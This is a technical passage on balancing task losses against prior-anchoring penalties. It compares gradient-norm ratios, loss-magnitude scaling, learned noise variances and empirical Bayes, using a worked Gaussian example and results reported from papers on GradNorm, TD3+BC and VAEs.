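The adversarial loss encourages realistic detail and is not a prior. *AlphaVAE* (2025), which handles images with transparency, applies the gradient ratio to its adversarial loss but not to its two anchoring terms. These are KL penalties towards a standard normal distribution and towards a reference encoder, and they have separate coefficients. They depend only on the encoder and have no gradient on the decoder's last layer, so using the ratio for them would require a different layer.

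Physics-informed neural networks, which approximate the solutions of differential equations, have a similar balancing problem. One loss measures how badly the network violates the equation inside a region, and another measures its error on the boundary. Yang, Heinlein and Kim (2025), in *Numerical Study on Hyper Parameter Settings for Neural Network Approximation*, describe a rule that divides the norm of the summed gradients by each term's own norm:

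new weight = 0.9 · old weight + 0.1 · ‖∇L₁ + ∇L₂‖ / ‖∇Lₖ‖

Without the moving average, both weighted gradients would have the same length, as in the ratio rule with ρ = 1.

An exact solution of the differential equation makes both losses zero, so in principle every positive weight leads to the same answer, and the weight affects only how quickly and accurately training gets there. But a prior and a dataset usually disagree, so the relative weight given to them determines the answer.

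### Where the ratio rule stops

The parameters stop changing when the combined gradient ∇L + λ∇A is zero, which requires ∇L and λ∇A to have equal lengths and opposite directions. Under the rule, λ∇A is always ρ times as long as ∇L, so unless ρ = 1, their lengths can be equal only if both are zero.

To see this in symbols, write u and v for the directions of the two gradients, as vectors of length 1. The combined gradient is

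‖∇L‖ · (u + ρv)

The vector in brackets has length at least |1 − ρ|. So if ρ is not 1, the only possible stopping points are minima or other flat points of the task loss, where ∇L = 0, and points where ∇A = 0 and the ratio is undefined.

The value of ρ also determines which term is guaranteed to decrease. If ρ is below 1, the anchoring term's gradient is always too small to cancel the task loss's gradient, so every sufficiently small step lowers the task loss. If ρ is above 1, every such step lowers the anchoring term. At ρ = 1, neither term rises, and training stops wherever the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

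In the running example, the gradients are 4(μ − 3) and μ. For a start between 0 and 3:

| ρ | Combined gradient | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2(3 − μ) | 3, the data's average |
| 1 | 0 | Wherever it started |
| 2 | 4(3 − μ) | 0, the prior mean |

With finite steps, the estimate at ρ = 2 hovers around 0 instead of stopping exactly there. None of the three settings moves the estimate to the Bayesian value of 1.5, although at ρ = 1 an estimate that starts at 1.5 stays there.

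With 400 measurements that still average 3, all these gradients become 100 times larger. Training moves faster, but each setting ends at the same estimate as before. The Bayesian estimate, however, rises to 2.97. Multiplying the task loss by 10 doesn't change where training ends either. The ratio rule therefore corrects for units, but it also cancels the extra weight that more data should have.

At ρ = 1, the rule gives λ = 4(3 − μ)/μ, which is the fixed weight that would make the current estimate optimal. λ is 8 at μ = 1, 4 at μ = 1.5 and 2 at μ = 2. A developer who saw only the final λ could mistake it for a considered judgement about the prior, when it only reflects the starting point.

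A large network's task loss can have many minima, so with ρ below 1, the anchoring term may steer training towards one near the reference, which can be useful. But it still can't trade fit to the data for closeness to the reference.

### Starting at the reference

Fine-tuning normally starts at the reference, where the anchoring term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the ratio's denominator is zero. In the running example, λ is already about 12,000 times ρ at μ = 0.001.

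Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents the program from crashing, but the optimizer's settings can then determine how strongly the prior affects the estimate. With ρ = 1, a constant of 10⁻⁶ and a step size of 0.01, λ is 12 million at μ = 0, but it multiplies a gradient of zero, so the task loss alone moves the estimate to 0.12. At the next step, λ is about 96, the gradients almost cancel, and the estimate practically stops. A step size of 0.001 would have left it at 0.012.

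The added constant makes the anchoring term's pull slightly too weak, so the estimate still moves slowly towards 3 and would need about 14 million steps to reach 1.5.

### Noise, limits and early stopping

Real training rarely follows the ratio rule to its end point. For example, a run with ρ = 0.5 that starts at μ = 1 with a step size of 0.01 would pass 1.5 after about 14 steps and 2.9 after about 150, so stopping early leaves the estimate between the prior and the data. A developer might then attribute to ρ an effect that comes from the length of the run.

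Training on small batches usually keeps the weight above zero, because the gradient of a batch is rarely zero even where the full gradient is. Suppose the four measurements are 2, 2, 2 and 6, and the program estimates the full gradient from one random measurement at a time. At μ = 3, where the full gradient is zero, the estimates are 4, 4, 4 and −12, with an average length of 6. The anchoring term's gradient is 3, so with ρ = 0.5 the weight averages 1 instead of falling to zero.

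With small steps, the estimate now settles around 2.4, the solution for a fixed weight of 1. Noisier measurements would raise the average weight and move the estimate closer to the prior, as Bayes' rule would. But the estimate also depends on the batch size, and using all four measurements at once returns it to 3. With 400 measurements that scatter in the same way, batches of one still lead to 2.4.

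Limits on λ can also determine the result. Code for training latent diffusion models, a type of image generator, caps the ratio at 10,000 before multiplying it by a preset factor. In the running example with ρ = 2, a cap of 4 would stop the estimate at 1.5 instead of 0. The cap then acts as a fixed coefficient, like a bound on β in a KL controller.

Measuring the norms on only one layer also weakens the rule. The penalty's gradient may be half as long as the task loss's gradient on the last layer but longer elsewhere in the network. Small steps then may not lower the task loss, and training may keep drifting instead of settling.

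### GradNorm's original results

Chen and colleagues tested GradNorm on photographs of indoor scenes. In the larger of their two datasets, with 90,000 images, a network predicted distances, the positions of key points in the room's layout, and surface directions. Lower errors are better:

| Training method | Distance (m) | Key points | Surface directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 0.689 | 8.39 | 0.142 |
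| Equal weights | 0.658 | 8.39 | 0.155 |
| GradNorm, α = 1.5 | 0.629 | 7.73 | 0.139 |
| GradNorm's average weights, held fixed | 0.638 | 7.69 | 0.137 |

The last row shows a new network trained with each weight fixed at its average over a GradNorm run. It did about as well as the one trained with GradNorm, which suggests that most of the benefit came from finding good weights rather than from changing them during training.

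The GradNorm paper also reports training 100 networks with random, fixed loss weights. None performed as well as GradNorm, but networks whose weights were closer to GradNorm's averages tended to do better. However, these runs lasted 15,000 steps instead of the usual 80,000, so the comparison may partly reflect how quickly each network learned.

GradNorm showed a weakness in a test on photographs of faces, where the classifiers for glasses and head pose soon gave the most common answer every time and stopped improving. Chen and colleagues note that GradNorm tends to keep increasing the weight of a task that is stuck in this way.

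### Tests against fixed weights

Later work compared adaptive methods with more carefully tuned baselines. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate English into two languages at once. For each language pair, they tried nine fixed mixtures of the two tasks at each of six learning rates. They tried GradNorm with the same learning rates and six values of α.

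Some fixed mixture matched every trade-off between French and Chinese that GradNorm and the other adaptive methods reached. In most runs, the adaptive weights barely changed. Computing a separate gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. Xin and colleagues gained more by using that time to train a deeper network, which improved results in both languages.

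They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. If all the losses are convex, every optimal trade-off between them minimizes a weighted sum of the losses for some fixed set of weights, so no adaptive method can beat training to convergence on a well-chosen weighted sum. Neural network losses aren't convex, so for them the claim depends on the experiments.

The pairing of French with Romanian is the most relevant to trust. French had about 41 million training examples and Romanian only 610,000. A fixed 30/70 mixture gave the best results on new text for both languages, while the adaptive methods weighted the languages nearly equally and did significantly worse. Xin and colleagues attribute the results mainly to how much regularization the smaller task received, which cannot be inferred from equal gradient norms.

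Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, used an even simpler baseline, the plain sum of the losses. With standard regularization and stabilization, no specialized method consistently beat it on three image benchmarks or in simulated robotics. In the robotics test with 50 tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours, while three of the specialized methods took more than a week. Kurin and colleagues did not test GradNorm, so their results are only indirect evidence against it.

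Kurin and colleagues' theory is closer to the ratio rule. They show that with two tasks, three of the methods they tested can stop wherever the tasks' gradients point in opposite directions, even if the sum of the losses could still fall. The same happens under the ratio rule at ρ = 1. They suggest that stopping short reduces overfitting, much as early stopping does. This accidental regularization could explain some of the gains in earlier papers, but nobody has chosen its strength.

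Constant weights have also performed well in image compression. *LiteVAE* (Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues, 2024) compared VQGAN's adaptive rule (with ρ = 0.5) with a constant weight. The realism score was 1.01 with both, and the constant slightly improved pixel accuracy, from 29.24 to 29.33 decibels. Although the adaptive rule is meant to balance the gradients, it produced less balanced gradient ratios than the constant did. *Epsilon-VAE* (2024) also found no benefit from the adaptive rule and fixed the weight at 0.5 for more stable training.

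*Generative Refinement Networks for Visual Synthesis* (2026) reports a tradeoff between realism and accuracy in choosing that constant. Raising the adversarial weight from 0.001 to 0.02 improved a measure of video realism from 48.6 to 28.6 (lower is better) but reduced pixel accuracy from 34.05 to 33.73 decibels. The developers chose 0.005 as a compromise. How much accuracy to give up for realism depends on what the videos are for, which can't be determined from gradient norms.

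### Differential equations

Yang and colleagues' results are more favourable to gradient balancing than their overall conclusion suggests. They trained physics-informed networks on three equations with known exact solutions: a smooth wave, a mixture of four frequencies, and a rapidly oscillating pattern with high contrast. They report the relative error averaged over five runs with different random starts.

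| Weight on the boundary loss | Smooth wave | Four frequencies | High contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 60% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.92% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.17% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.070% | 0.76% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.051% | 1.9% | 100% |
| Gradient-norm rule | 0.084% | 6.4% | 0.70% |

The best constant won on the first two problems and the gradient-norm rule won on the third. Yang and colleagues conclude that no weighting scheme was better overall than a constant for these networks. Their direct comparison lists somewhat larger errors for the best constant on the last two problems, 1.3% and 1.6%, but this doesn't change which method won on each problem.

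However, they picked the best constant by comparing the results with the exact solution, which someone solving a new equation wouldn't have. The gradient-norm rule needed no such search. It beat a weight of 1 by a wide margin on every problem, and it avoided the complete failure that a weight of 10,000 caused on the third. This is an advantage for someone who can do only one run.

### Balancing data losses and finding a starting value

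These methods are still in use. *A Hybrid Virtual Element Method and Deep Learning Approach* (Enabe and Provasi, 2025) uses GradNorm to balance a data loss against material penalties in a model of bending beams. GradNorm also appears in a doctoral course's *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), alongside several other ways of adjusting loss weights during training.

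Gradient matching is easiest to justify when all the terms are data losses that should fall together. If a network predicts both distances and surface directions, there is no natural way to weigh an error in metres against an error in angle, and poorly chosen weights can leave one task almost untrained. Equal gradient norms at least ensure that every task affects the shared layers. Measuring the norms can also take little extra time. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on indoor scenes, GradNorm added only about 5% to training time when they measured the norms on a single layer.

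Another sensible use is to measure the ratio once and then freeze the weight. sage-gw's *Source code for sage.architecture.custom_losses.gradient_balancer* does this for auxiliary losses, deriving their weights from gradient norms in a separate calibration run and keeping them fixed in production runs. Freezing the weight restores an ordinary objective, whose solution can lie between the extremes.

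For a prior-anchoring term, the frozen value of λ depends heavily on where the developer measures it. With ρ = 0.5 in the running example, measuring at μ = 1 gives λ = 4 and a final estimate of 1.5, which happens to match the Bayesian answer. Measuring at μ = 0.1, close to the reference, gives λ = 58 and an estimate of 0.19. A developer could instead measure the ratio after some training without the penalty, treat the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and test several weights around it on held-out data.

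## Loss-magnitude scaling and learned uncertainty weights

Other rules set each term's weight from the term's current size instead of its gradient norm. A developer can divide a term by its own average, or add a trainable noise parameter that settles at a value determined by the term's size. Both methods correct for units. They can work well on the task loss, but applying them to the anchoring term can pull the model all the way back to the reference, regardless of the data.

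### Dividing the value term by its size

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record of past actions and rewards, without collecting new data. The algorithm learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after action a in state s. These estimates are unreliable for actions that the dataset doesn't contain, so a policy that only maximizes Q tends to choose actions whose values Q overestimates.

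Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by penalizing the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. Their method, TD3+BC, adds this penalty to an existing algorithm called TD3. (BC stands for behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to imitate recorded actions.) It maximizes the average over the dataset of

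2.5 · Q(s, π(s)) / mean|Q| − (π(s) − a)²

Here π(s) is the policy's action, a is the recorded action, and mean|Q| is the average absolute value of Q over the current batch. The program treats mean|Q| as a constant when differentiating.

Without the division, the two terms would be on unrelated scales. If actions lie between −1 and 1, the squared distance is at most 4, while Q grows with the size of the rewards. In Q's original units, the weight on the anchoring term is 0.4 · mean|Q|, so multiplying the rewards by 10 also multiplies the weight by 10 and leaves the best policy unchanged. Fujimoto and Gu add that the division keeps gradients similar in size across tasks, so one learning rate works for all of them.

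The rule does not correct for a constant added to the rewards. Suppose a task never ends and the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, is 0.99. Adding 1 to every reward then raises every Q-value by 100 without changing which action is best. If the Q-values were all positive and averaged 100, they now average 200, and the pull towards the recorded actions doubles.

On 15 datasets from simulated robots, TD3+BC scored a total of 979, compared with 975 for the best of the more complicated methods and 595 for imitation alone. Training took 39 minutes instead of more than two hours. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as a "simple and strong baseline".

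### The constant that remains

Fujimoto and Gu used 2.5 for every dataset. Values of 2 and 3 performed about equally well, while 1 and 4 did worse on some datasets.

A larger change to the constant gives very different results across datasets. In *Improving TD3-BC*, Beeson and Montana (2022) kept the division by mean|Q| but moved the constant to the imitation term, where 2.5 becomes its reciprocal, 0.4. They then tried a value one-fifth as large. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert.

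| Robot and source of the data | Weight of 0.4 | Weight of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-skilled agent | 48.5 | 55.9 |
| Hopper, that agent's training history | 55.2 | 90.6 |
| Hopper, medium-skilled agent | 56.6 | 14.8 |
| Walker2d, medium-skilled agent | 83.3 | 5.0 |
| Walker2d, expert agent | 110.2 | 4.5 |

Reward scale can't explain these differences, because every run divided Q by its mean absolute value, mean|Q|. The datasets differ in how good the recorded actions are and in how reliable the Q estimates are for actions unlike the recorded ones, neither of which mean|Q| measures.

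Beeson and Montana also changed the weight during training. They trained normally with 0.4, then froze the Q estimates and continued training the policy alone with 0.08. The Hopper score with medium-skilled data rose from 56.6 to 100.1, and the Walker2d score rose from 83.3 to 89.1 instead of collapsing. They argue that Q first becomes accurate close to the data and may then generalize to actions further away, so a weight that was too small at the start becomes safe later. This is an argument about trust, since the weaker pull depends on better value estimates. But on three of the 12 datasets, every reduction they tried hurt performance, so they left the weight at 0.4.

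Other projects also retuned the constant. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* that TD3+BC worked better with 0.2 than with 2.5 for a pair of simulated robotic hands. The lower value makes the pull towards the recorded actions 12.5 times stronger. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) uses ReBRAC, a successor to TD3+BC, and lists separate coefficients for each dataset and each reward function.

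*Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that dividing by mean|Q| made almost no difference to FQL, a related method whose imitation coefficient is set separately for each dataset. This is expected, because a coefficient tuned on one dataset already accounts for the scale of its rewards. Dividing by mean|Q| is most useful for reusing a coefficient without tuning it again.

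### A KL weight that rises with the reward

TD3+BC raises the weight for a whole batch to cancel a change of units. Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *GuirlVG*, raise it for individual responses because they consider high rewards a warning sign. Their model looks at a screenshot and an instruction and predicts where to click. They trained it with GRPO, which already standardizes the rewards, and multiplied the KL weight for each response by

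reward / maximum possible reward

The maximum score is 2, with one point for the format and one for a click inside the right element. A perfect response gets the full β, a well-formatted wrong answer gets half of it, and a response that scores zero gets no penalty.

Kang and colleagues argue that high-reward responses are the most likely to cause overoptimization. The KL term may not restrain them, because it can stay small when the original model already considered the response likely. Here is the accuracy on a standard benchmark after 500 training steps:

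| β | Multiplied by the reward ratio? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | No | 83.4% |
| 0 | No | 84.7% |
| 0.0001 | No | 85.6% |
| 0.0001 | Yes | 87.4% |
| 0.000001 | Yes | 77.5% |

The factor added 1.8 points at the best β, but the last row makes this gain hard to interpret. A β of one millionth should behave almost like no penalty, yet accuracy was 7.2 points lower than with β = 0. Kang and colleagues conclude that β was too small, but differences between runs seem a more likely explanation. If those differences can reach 7 points, a gain of 1.8 could be chance. The ratio is also never above 1, so it lowers the average penalty. A constant somewhat below 0.0001 might have done as well, but the table doesn't include one.

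The case for the factor is also weaker here than with a learned reward model, because the program checks each click against the known position of the correct element.

### Learning the weights from a Gaussian likelihood

In *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017) trained a network to label the objects in street scenes and estimate depth. Its performance depended heavily on the loss weights, and each trial could take days. To avoid choosing the weights by hand, they proposed learning each task's noise along with the network.

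If a network predicts f for an observation y, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the negative log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

(y − f)²/(2σ²) + ln σ

For two tasks with squared errors L₁ and L₂, the objective becomes

L₁/(2σ₁²) + ln σ₁ + L₂/(2σ₂²) + ln σ₂

A larger σ reduces the weight on that task's error. The ln σ term stops σ from growing without limit, since training could otherwise lower the objective by shrinking every weight toward zero. Kendall and colleagues train the logarithm of σ² instead of σ, which avoids dividing by zero and keeps the variance positive.

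We can work out where each σ settles. For a fixed L, the derivative with respect to σ is −L/σ³ + 1/σ, which is zero when σ² = L. Substituting this back gives

L/(2L) + ½ ln L = ½ + ½ ln L

The learned weight on each loss is therefore 1/(2L), and each weighted loss equals ½. Although the derivation starts from noise, the result is loss-magnitude matching. The objective becomes ½ ln(L₁L₂) + 1, so the network minimizes the product of its losses. Cutting either loss by 10% lowers the objective by the same amount, whatever the loss's units, because rescaling a loss only adds a constant to its logarithm.

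For classification, Kendall and colleagues divide the network's scores by σ² before converting them to probabilities. After an approximation that is exact at σ = 1, the term becomes L/σ² + ln σ, where L is the cross-entropy. This is smallest when σ² = 2L, so the weight 1/σ² is again 1/(2L).

In a test on small versions of street photographs, learned weights gave a depth error of 0.533 pixels, compared with 0.573 for the best fixed mixture of labelling and depth and 0.640 for a network trained only on depth. The comparison may not isolate the effect of balance, because learned weights can also change the size of each update. They can add up to any amount, whereas the fixed weights always added up to 1, and all the runs used the same learning rate.

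### Learned weights on an anchoring term

Nothing in the code stops a developer from treating the anchoring term as a second task. In the running example, the squared errors of the four measurements add up to 12 + 4(μ − 3)², and the squared distance from the prior mean is μ². With one learned σ for each, the program minimizes

½ ln(12 + 4(μ − 3)²) + ½ ln μ²

or, equivalently, the product of the two losses:

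| μ | Squared errors | Squared distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 108 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 1 | 28 | 1 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 45.6 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 48 | 0 | 0 |

The product decreases all the way to the prior mean, 0. Any other stationary point would have to satisfy 2μ² − 9μ + 12 = 0, which has no real solution. The estimate therefore moves to 0 from any starting point, and the measurements have no effect on the result.

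Part of the problem is a miscount. Four measurements with the same noise contribute four ln σ terms to the negative log-likelihood, but the code above includes only one. With the right number, the learned σ² is the squared error per measurement, and the program minimizes

4 ln(12 + 4(μ − 3)²) + ln μ²

The derivative is now zero where 5μ² − 18μ + 12 = 0, which gives a local maximum at about 0.88 and a local minimum at about 2.72. At the local minimum, the effective weight is 0.42 instead of the Bayesian 4. If the program keeps both variances at their best values, an estimate that starts above 0.88 settles at 2.72, while one that starts between 0 and 0.88 moves to 0, where the objective falls without limit. A run that starts at the reference is below 0.88, so it does not reach the local minimum.

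The collapse comes from the Gaussian prior. Learning a variance for the anchoring term means estimating τ, the prior's standard deviation, and the only evidence about τ is the distance of μ from the prior mean of 0. The best-fitting τ² is therefore μ². An estimate of μ close to 0 implies a narrow prior, which pulls the estimate closer still. At exactly 0, the inferred variance is zero and the prior density is infinite, which no finite misfit to the data can outweigh. Empirical Bayes avoids the collapse by averaging over possible values of μ instead of choosing one.

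A lower limit on τ removes the infinity, but the limit can determine the estimate. With the correct count and a start at the reference, the estimate stays at 0.26 when the minimum τ is 0.5 but rises to 2.72 when the minimum is 1. A programmer who adds such a limit to prevent a numerical error may not realize that it acts as a judgement about the prior.

Counting the parameters and measurements correctly doesn't solve the problem for a large network. Each anchored parameter adds its own ln τ, so with a million parameters and 10,000 measurements, the logarithm of the anchoring term gets 100 times the weight of the logarithm of the task loss.

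Applied to a KL penalty, the same rule would give a weight of 500 at 0.001 nats and 0.05 at 10 nats. The weight would be largest when the policy is close to the reference, where the penalty is least needed, and would shrink as the policy moved away. A KL controller does the reverse. Using a negated reward as the loss L causes another problem, because L can then be negative. When it is, both L/(2σ²) and ln σ fall without limit as σ shrinks, so the learned weight on the reward grows without bound.

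### Noise in the data and trust in the prior

The Bayesian weight is σ²/τ², and estimating the two variances requires different evidence. Repeated measurements scatter around their average, so the data contain information about σ. In the running example, the data contain almost no information about τ, because there is only one μ.

A sensible compromise is to learn σ and leave τ to the developer. With τ fixed at 1, the program minimizes

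2 ln(12 + 4(μ − 3)²) + ½μ²

Only the task loss is inside a logarithm now. TD3+BC has the same form, with one term divided by its size and the other in fixed units. The counterpart to TD3+BC's constant of 2.5 would be half the number of measurements, which is 2 here.

| Situation | Learned σ² | Estimate | Bayesian estimate, σ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6.4 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| Squared errors multiplied by 10 | 64 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
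| 400 measurements with the same average and scatter | 3.0 | 2.98 | 2.97 |
| Noise standard deviation of 4 instead of 2 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Prior standard deviation of 0.5, but τ left at 1 | 6.4 | 1.15 | 0.6 |

(For the noisier instrument, the squared deviations from the average are four times larger.)

The estimate no longer collapses, and unlike a KL target or a gradient ratio, it responds to both the amount of data and the noise. With only four measurements, the learned variance is too high because it includes the misfit caused by the prior pulling the fit away from the data. With 400 measurements, this error almost disappears.

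The last row is the relevant one for trust in the prior. Someone with good reason to expect μ to be within about 0.5 of zero should get an estimate of 0.6. Learning σ cannot supply that information, so the developer has to enter it through τ.

Learning σ also requires measurable errors, which a regression gets by comparing each prediction with an observation. A policy trained on a reward model's scores has no such errors, so a σ fitted to those scores would measure only their scale.

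### Variational autoencoders with learned noise

A variational autoencoder suits this division because the developer fixes the prior in advance, while the noise in the reconstructed images is unknown. A standard normal prior needs little external justification, because the encoder and decoder can adapt to whatever scale the codes have.

The β-VAE puts an adjustable weight on the KL term:

(D/2) · MSE + β · KL

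D is the number of values in an image and MSE is the mean squared error of the reconstruction. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2021), in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, replaced this weight with a learned noise level in a model they call the σ-VAE:

D ln σ + (D/(2σ²)) · MSE + KL

For any fixed σ, the first term is a constant, and multiplying the rest by σ² gives the β-VAE objective with β = σ². Choosing β by hand therefore amounts to guessing the noise variance. (Some papers, including this one, write σ² = β/2, which is correct when the reconstruction term is the full squared error instead of half of it.)

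The best σ² is the MSE, and substituting it gives (D/2) ln MSE + KL, plus a constant. Because the KL term stays outside the logarithm, reducing it to zero lowers the objective by only a finite amount, which removes the infinite pull towards the prior.

Rybkin and colleagues compared the two on photographs of house numbers. The score measures how realistic newly generated images are, and lower is better.

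| Model | β | Image score |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.001 | 44.5 |
| β-VAE | 0.01 | 27.9 |
| β-VAE | 0.1 | 28.3 |
| β-VAE | 1 | 70.4 |
| β-VAE | 10 | 219.3 |
| σ-VAE | 0.006 (learned) | 22.3 |

One run with learned noise beat five hand-picked weights, and its β ended up close to the best of them. A finer search around 0.006 might have matched its result, but the method is meant to make that search unnecessary.

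The result depends on adding up the errors correctly. Code often averages the reconstruction error over the values in an image and the KL divergence over the numbers in a code. For an image with 3,072 values and a code with 64 numbers, averaging gives the KL term 48 times too much weight relative to the reconstruction error. Someone who tunes β by hand corrects for this without noticing, but learning σ does not correct for it, because the objective is no longer the one the probability model implies.

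### The Beta-Sigma VAE objection

In *Beta-Sigma VAE*, Kim and Lee (2024) accept that β and the noise variance are interchangeable when the variance is fixed, but reject the further claim that the best variance is also the best β. The best variance is the one that makes the data most probable, while the best β depends on whether the developer wants, for example, realistic new images or codes that separate factors such as size and position.

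Once the program learns the variance, the two numbers are no longer interchangeable, and Kim and Lee put β back:

(D/2) ln MSE + β · KL

They trained this model, the Beta-Sigma VAE, five times at each β and averaged the results. On photographs of celebrities, with higher log-likelihoods and lower image scores being better, they found:

| β | Log-likelihood bound on new images | Image score |
|---|---|---|
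| 0.1 | 12,996 | 130.2 |
| 1 | 14,384 | 90.8 |
| 10 | 13,205 | 73.7 |
| 100 | 7,668 | 106.2 |

The likelihood was highest at β = 1, as the probability model implies, but the images looked most realistic at β = 10. Handwritten digits showed the same pattern. A stronger pull toward the prior helps because it makes the training codes resemble the codes the model draws from the prior to generate images. With a fixed variance, the best image score for the celebrity photographs was 126.4, so learning the variance and adjusting β both helped.

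Rybkin and colleagues had found that image quality was best at β = 1 once the noise was learned. The two results needn't conflict, since Kim and Lee used small networks whose codes may have matched the prior less well. But Kim and Lee's result shows that β = 1 is not always best for generating images.

A learned variance therefore sets the part of the weight that depends on noise, but the developer still has to choose how strongly to pull the codes toward the prior. Kim and Lee's β is easier to interpret than the usual one because it doesn't include a guess about noise. A β of 10 means that the developer weights closeness to the prior ten times as heavily as the likelihood alone would justify.

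### When the learned noise goes wrong

The logarithm of the task loss also diverges if a model fits its training data perfectly. As L approaches zero, ln L goes to minus infinity and the learned weight 1/(2L) grows without limit.

The weight is already wrong well before that point. Suppose a network has memorized much of its training set, so that its mean squared error is 0.01 there and 1 on new data. The learned noise variance is then about 0.01 instead of 1, which makes the regularization towards the prior 100 times too weak. Overfitting makes the data look more reliable than they are, and so weakens the regularization when it matters most. With several tasks, a task that the network has memorized dominates training in the same way.

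A falling loss also changes the size of the updates. If L drops from 50 to 0.05, its weight rises from 0.01 to 10. Under plain gradient descent, this is the same as multiplying that loss's learning rate by 1,000. Optimizers that rescale their gradients, such as Adam, cancel much of any change that affects all the terms together. Rybkin and colleagues found that learning σ by gradient descent needed a carefully chosen learning rate, so they also tried setting σ² directly to the MSE of each batch, which requires no learning rate for σ. This gave a better likelihood than learning σ on most of their datasets, but on the house numbers the image score was 27.3, only slightly better than with the best hand-tuned β.

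More flexible noise models fail more easily. When Rybkin and colleagues let the network predict a separate variance for each pixel, training often diverged because some variances approached zero. Limiting the variances prevented this, but the image score on house numbers was still much worse than with one shared variance (114.7 versus 22.3; lower is better), even though the likelihood bound was slightly better. They attribute this to the model fitting the pixels it could predict well at the expense of the rest of the image.

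*On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in networks that predict both a value and its noise level for each input. A flexible network can account for a surprising observation either by fitting it closely or by predicting more noise. Small changes in regularization can switch the network abruptly from one to the other, and repeated runs with the same settings can differ substantially.

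They prove that penalizing only the predictions or only the noise levels still leaves the objective without a minimum, so both need a penalty. Their repair is

ρ · (negative log-likelihood) + (1 − ρ) · [γ · (size of the prediction network's weights) + (1 − γ) · (size of the noise network's weights)]

where size means the sum of squares, and ρ and γ lie between 0 and 1. The first number divides the emphasis between fitting the data and keeping both functions smooth, and the second divides the smoothing between them. Their analysis suggests that a developer can search along a single line through these settings instead of trying every combination. That makes the search much cheaper, but the noise level that was supposed to replace a hand-chosen weight now needs a hand-chosen weight of its own.

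## Estimating the weight from data

Learning the noise level still leaves the developer to choose τ, the prior's standard deviation. Empirical Bayes, or evidence maximization, estimates τ as well by choosing the value with the highest marginal likelihood (the evidence), which is the likelihood of the data averaged over the prior.

In the running example, the average of the four measurements has an error variance of 4/4 = 1, and μ itself has a prior variance of τ². Before anyone measures anything, the average is therefore a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ² + 1. The probability density at the observed value of 3 is

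exp( −9 / (2(τ² + 1)) ) / √(2π(τ² + 1))

An average of 3 is unlikely if τ is small, and also if τ is very large, because the probability is then spread over a wide range of averages. The density at 3 is highest when τ² + 1 = 9, so τ² = 8. The weight is then 4/8 = 0.5 and the estimate is about 2.67.

| τ | λ | Density at the observed average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Very large | 0.004 | 0 |
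| 1 | 4 | 0.030 | 1.5 |
| 2.83 | 0.5 | 0.081 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.038 | 2.97 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 3.00 |

### Why averaging avoids the collapse

Jointly optimizing μ and τ can collapse onto the prior mean because shrinking τ makes the prior's peak taller. Averaging over μ removes this effect, since the peak also gets narrower and the prior's total probability stays at 1. As τ shrinks, the average likelihood approaches the likelihood at μ = 0, which is 18 times lower than the best value in the table.

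The weight cannot be tuned by minimizing the penalized training loss. As Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024) point out in *Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, the minimizing weight is always zero, because removing a penalty can only lower the total.

The difference between averaging and joint optimization comes down to one factor, the effective number of parameters, which the physicist David MacKay introduced. It measures how many parameters the data determine, as opposed to the prior. Each parameter contributes the share of its posterior precision (one divided by the variance) that comes from the data. For the single parameter μ, this is

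γ = (n/σ²) / (n/σ² + 1/τ²) = n / (n + λ)

With four measurements and λ = 0.5, γ is 0.89. The τ that maximizes the evidence satisfies

τ² = (estimate of μ)² / γ

which here is 7.11/0.89 = 8. Joint optimization leaves out the division by γ. Suppose a program starts at τ = 0.1, where the estimate of μ is 0.03 and γ is about 0.01. Without the division, the next τ is 0.03, and the collapse has begun. With the division, the next τ is 0.30, and further updates take it to 2.83.

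### Evidence as a measure of trust

Evidence maximization responds to the reliability of the data. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2, the chosen τ² falls to 5, λ rises to 3.2 and the estimate falls to 1.67. But the weight also depends on how far the data lie from the prior mean:

| Average of the four measurements | τ² | λ | Estimate | Estimate with λ fixed at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
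| 1 | 0 | Infinite | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 80 | 0.05 | 8.89 | 4.5 |

The rule gives the data no weight when the average is within one standard error of the prior mean, and gives the prior almost no weight when the average is far from it.

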